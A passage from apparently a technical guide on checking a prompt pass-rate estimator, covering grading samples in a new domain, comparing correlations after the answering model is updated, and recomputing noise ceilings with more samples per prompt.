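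When a new kind of request arrives, grading eight answers to each of 100 prompts gives a rough check of the estimator. If the correlation within the new domain is close to its ceiling and only the probabilities are wrong, recalibration is enough. If the correlation is near zero, the team can't use the estimator to choose which of these prompts to defer, and should treat them all alike, based on their average pass rate, until it has trained the estimator on labels from that domain.

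### The answering model changes

An update to the answering model can make a good estimator inaccurate. After an update, the team should sample the new model's answers to the same test prompts and compare three correlations: the estimator's scores with the old pass rates, its scores with the new pass rates, and the old pass rates with the new ones.

Suppose that, after correcting for sampling noise, the estimator's correlation with the old pass rates is 0.80, and the correlation between the old and new pass rates is 0.70. If the estimator's mistakes are unrelated to the changes in the model, its correlation with the new pass rates should be about $0.80\times0.70=0.56$. A result near 0.56 suggests that the estimator still describes the old model, and the remedy is to retrain it on new labels.

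A result of 0.30 would suggest that the estimator has changed too. This can easily happen with a probe, because the update changes the hidden states the probe takes as input. It can also happen with verbalized confidence, because the updated model writes the scores. A separate model that scores only the prompt gives the same scores as before.

The noise ceiling also needs recomputing. If the new model is much better, its pass rates may average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.09. With eight samples per prompt, the ceiling on ordinary correlation is then about 0.66, compared with 0.89 for evenly spread pass rates. A lower measured correlation may therefore come from label noise. Using 64 samples per prompt raises the new model's ceiling to 0.93.
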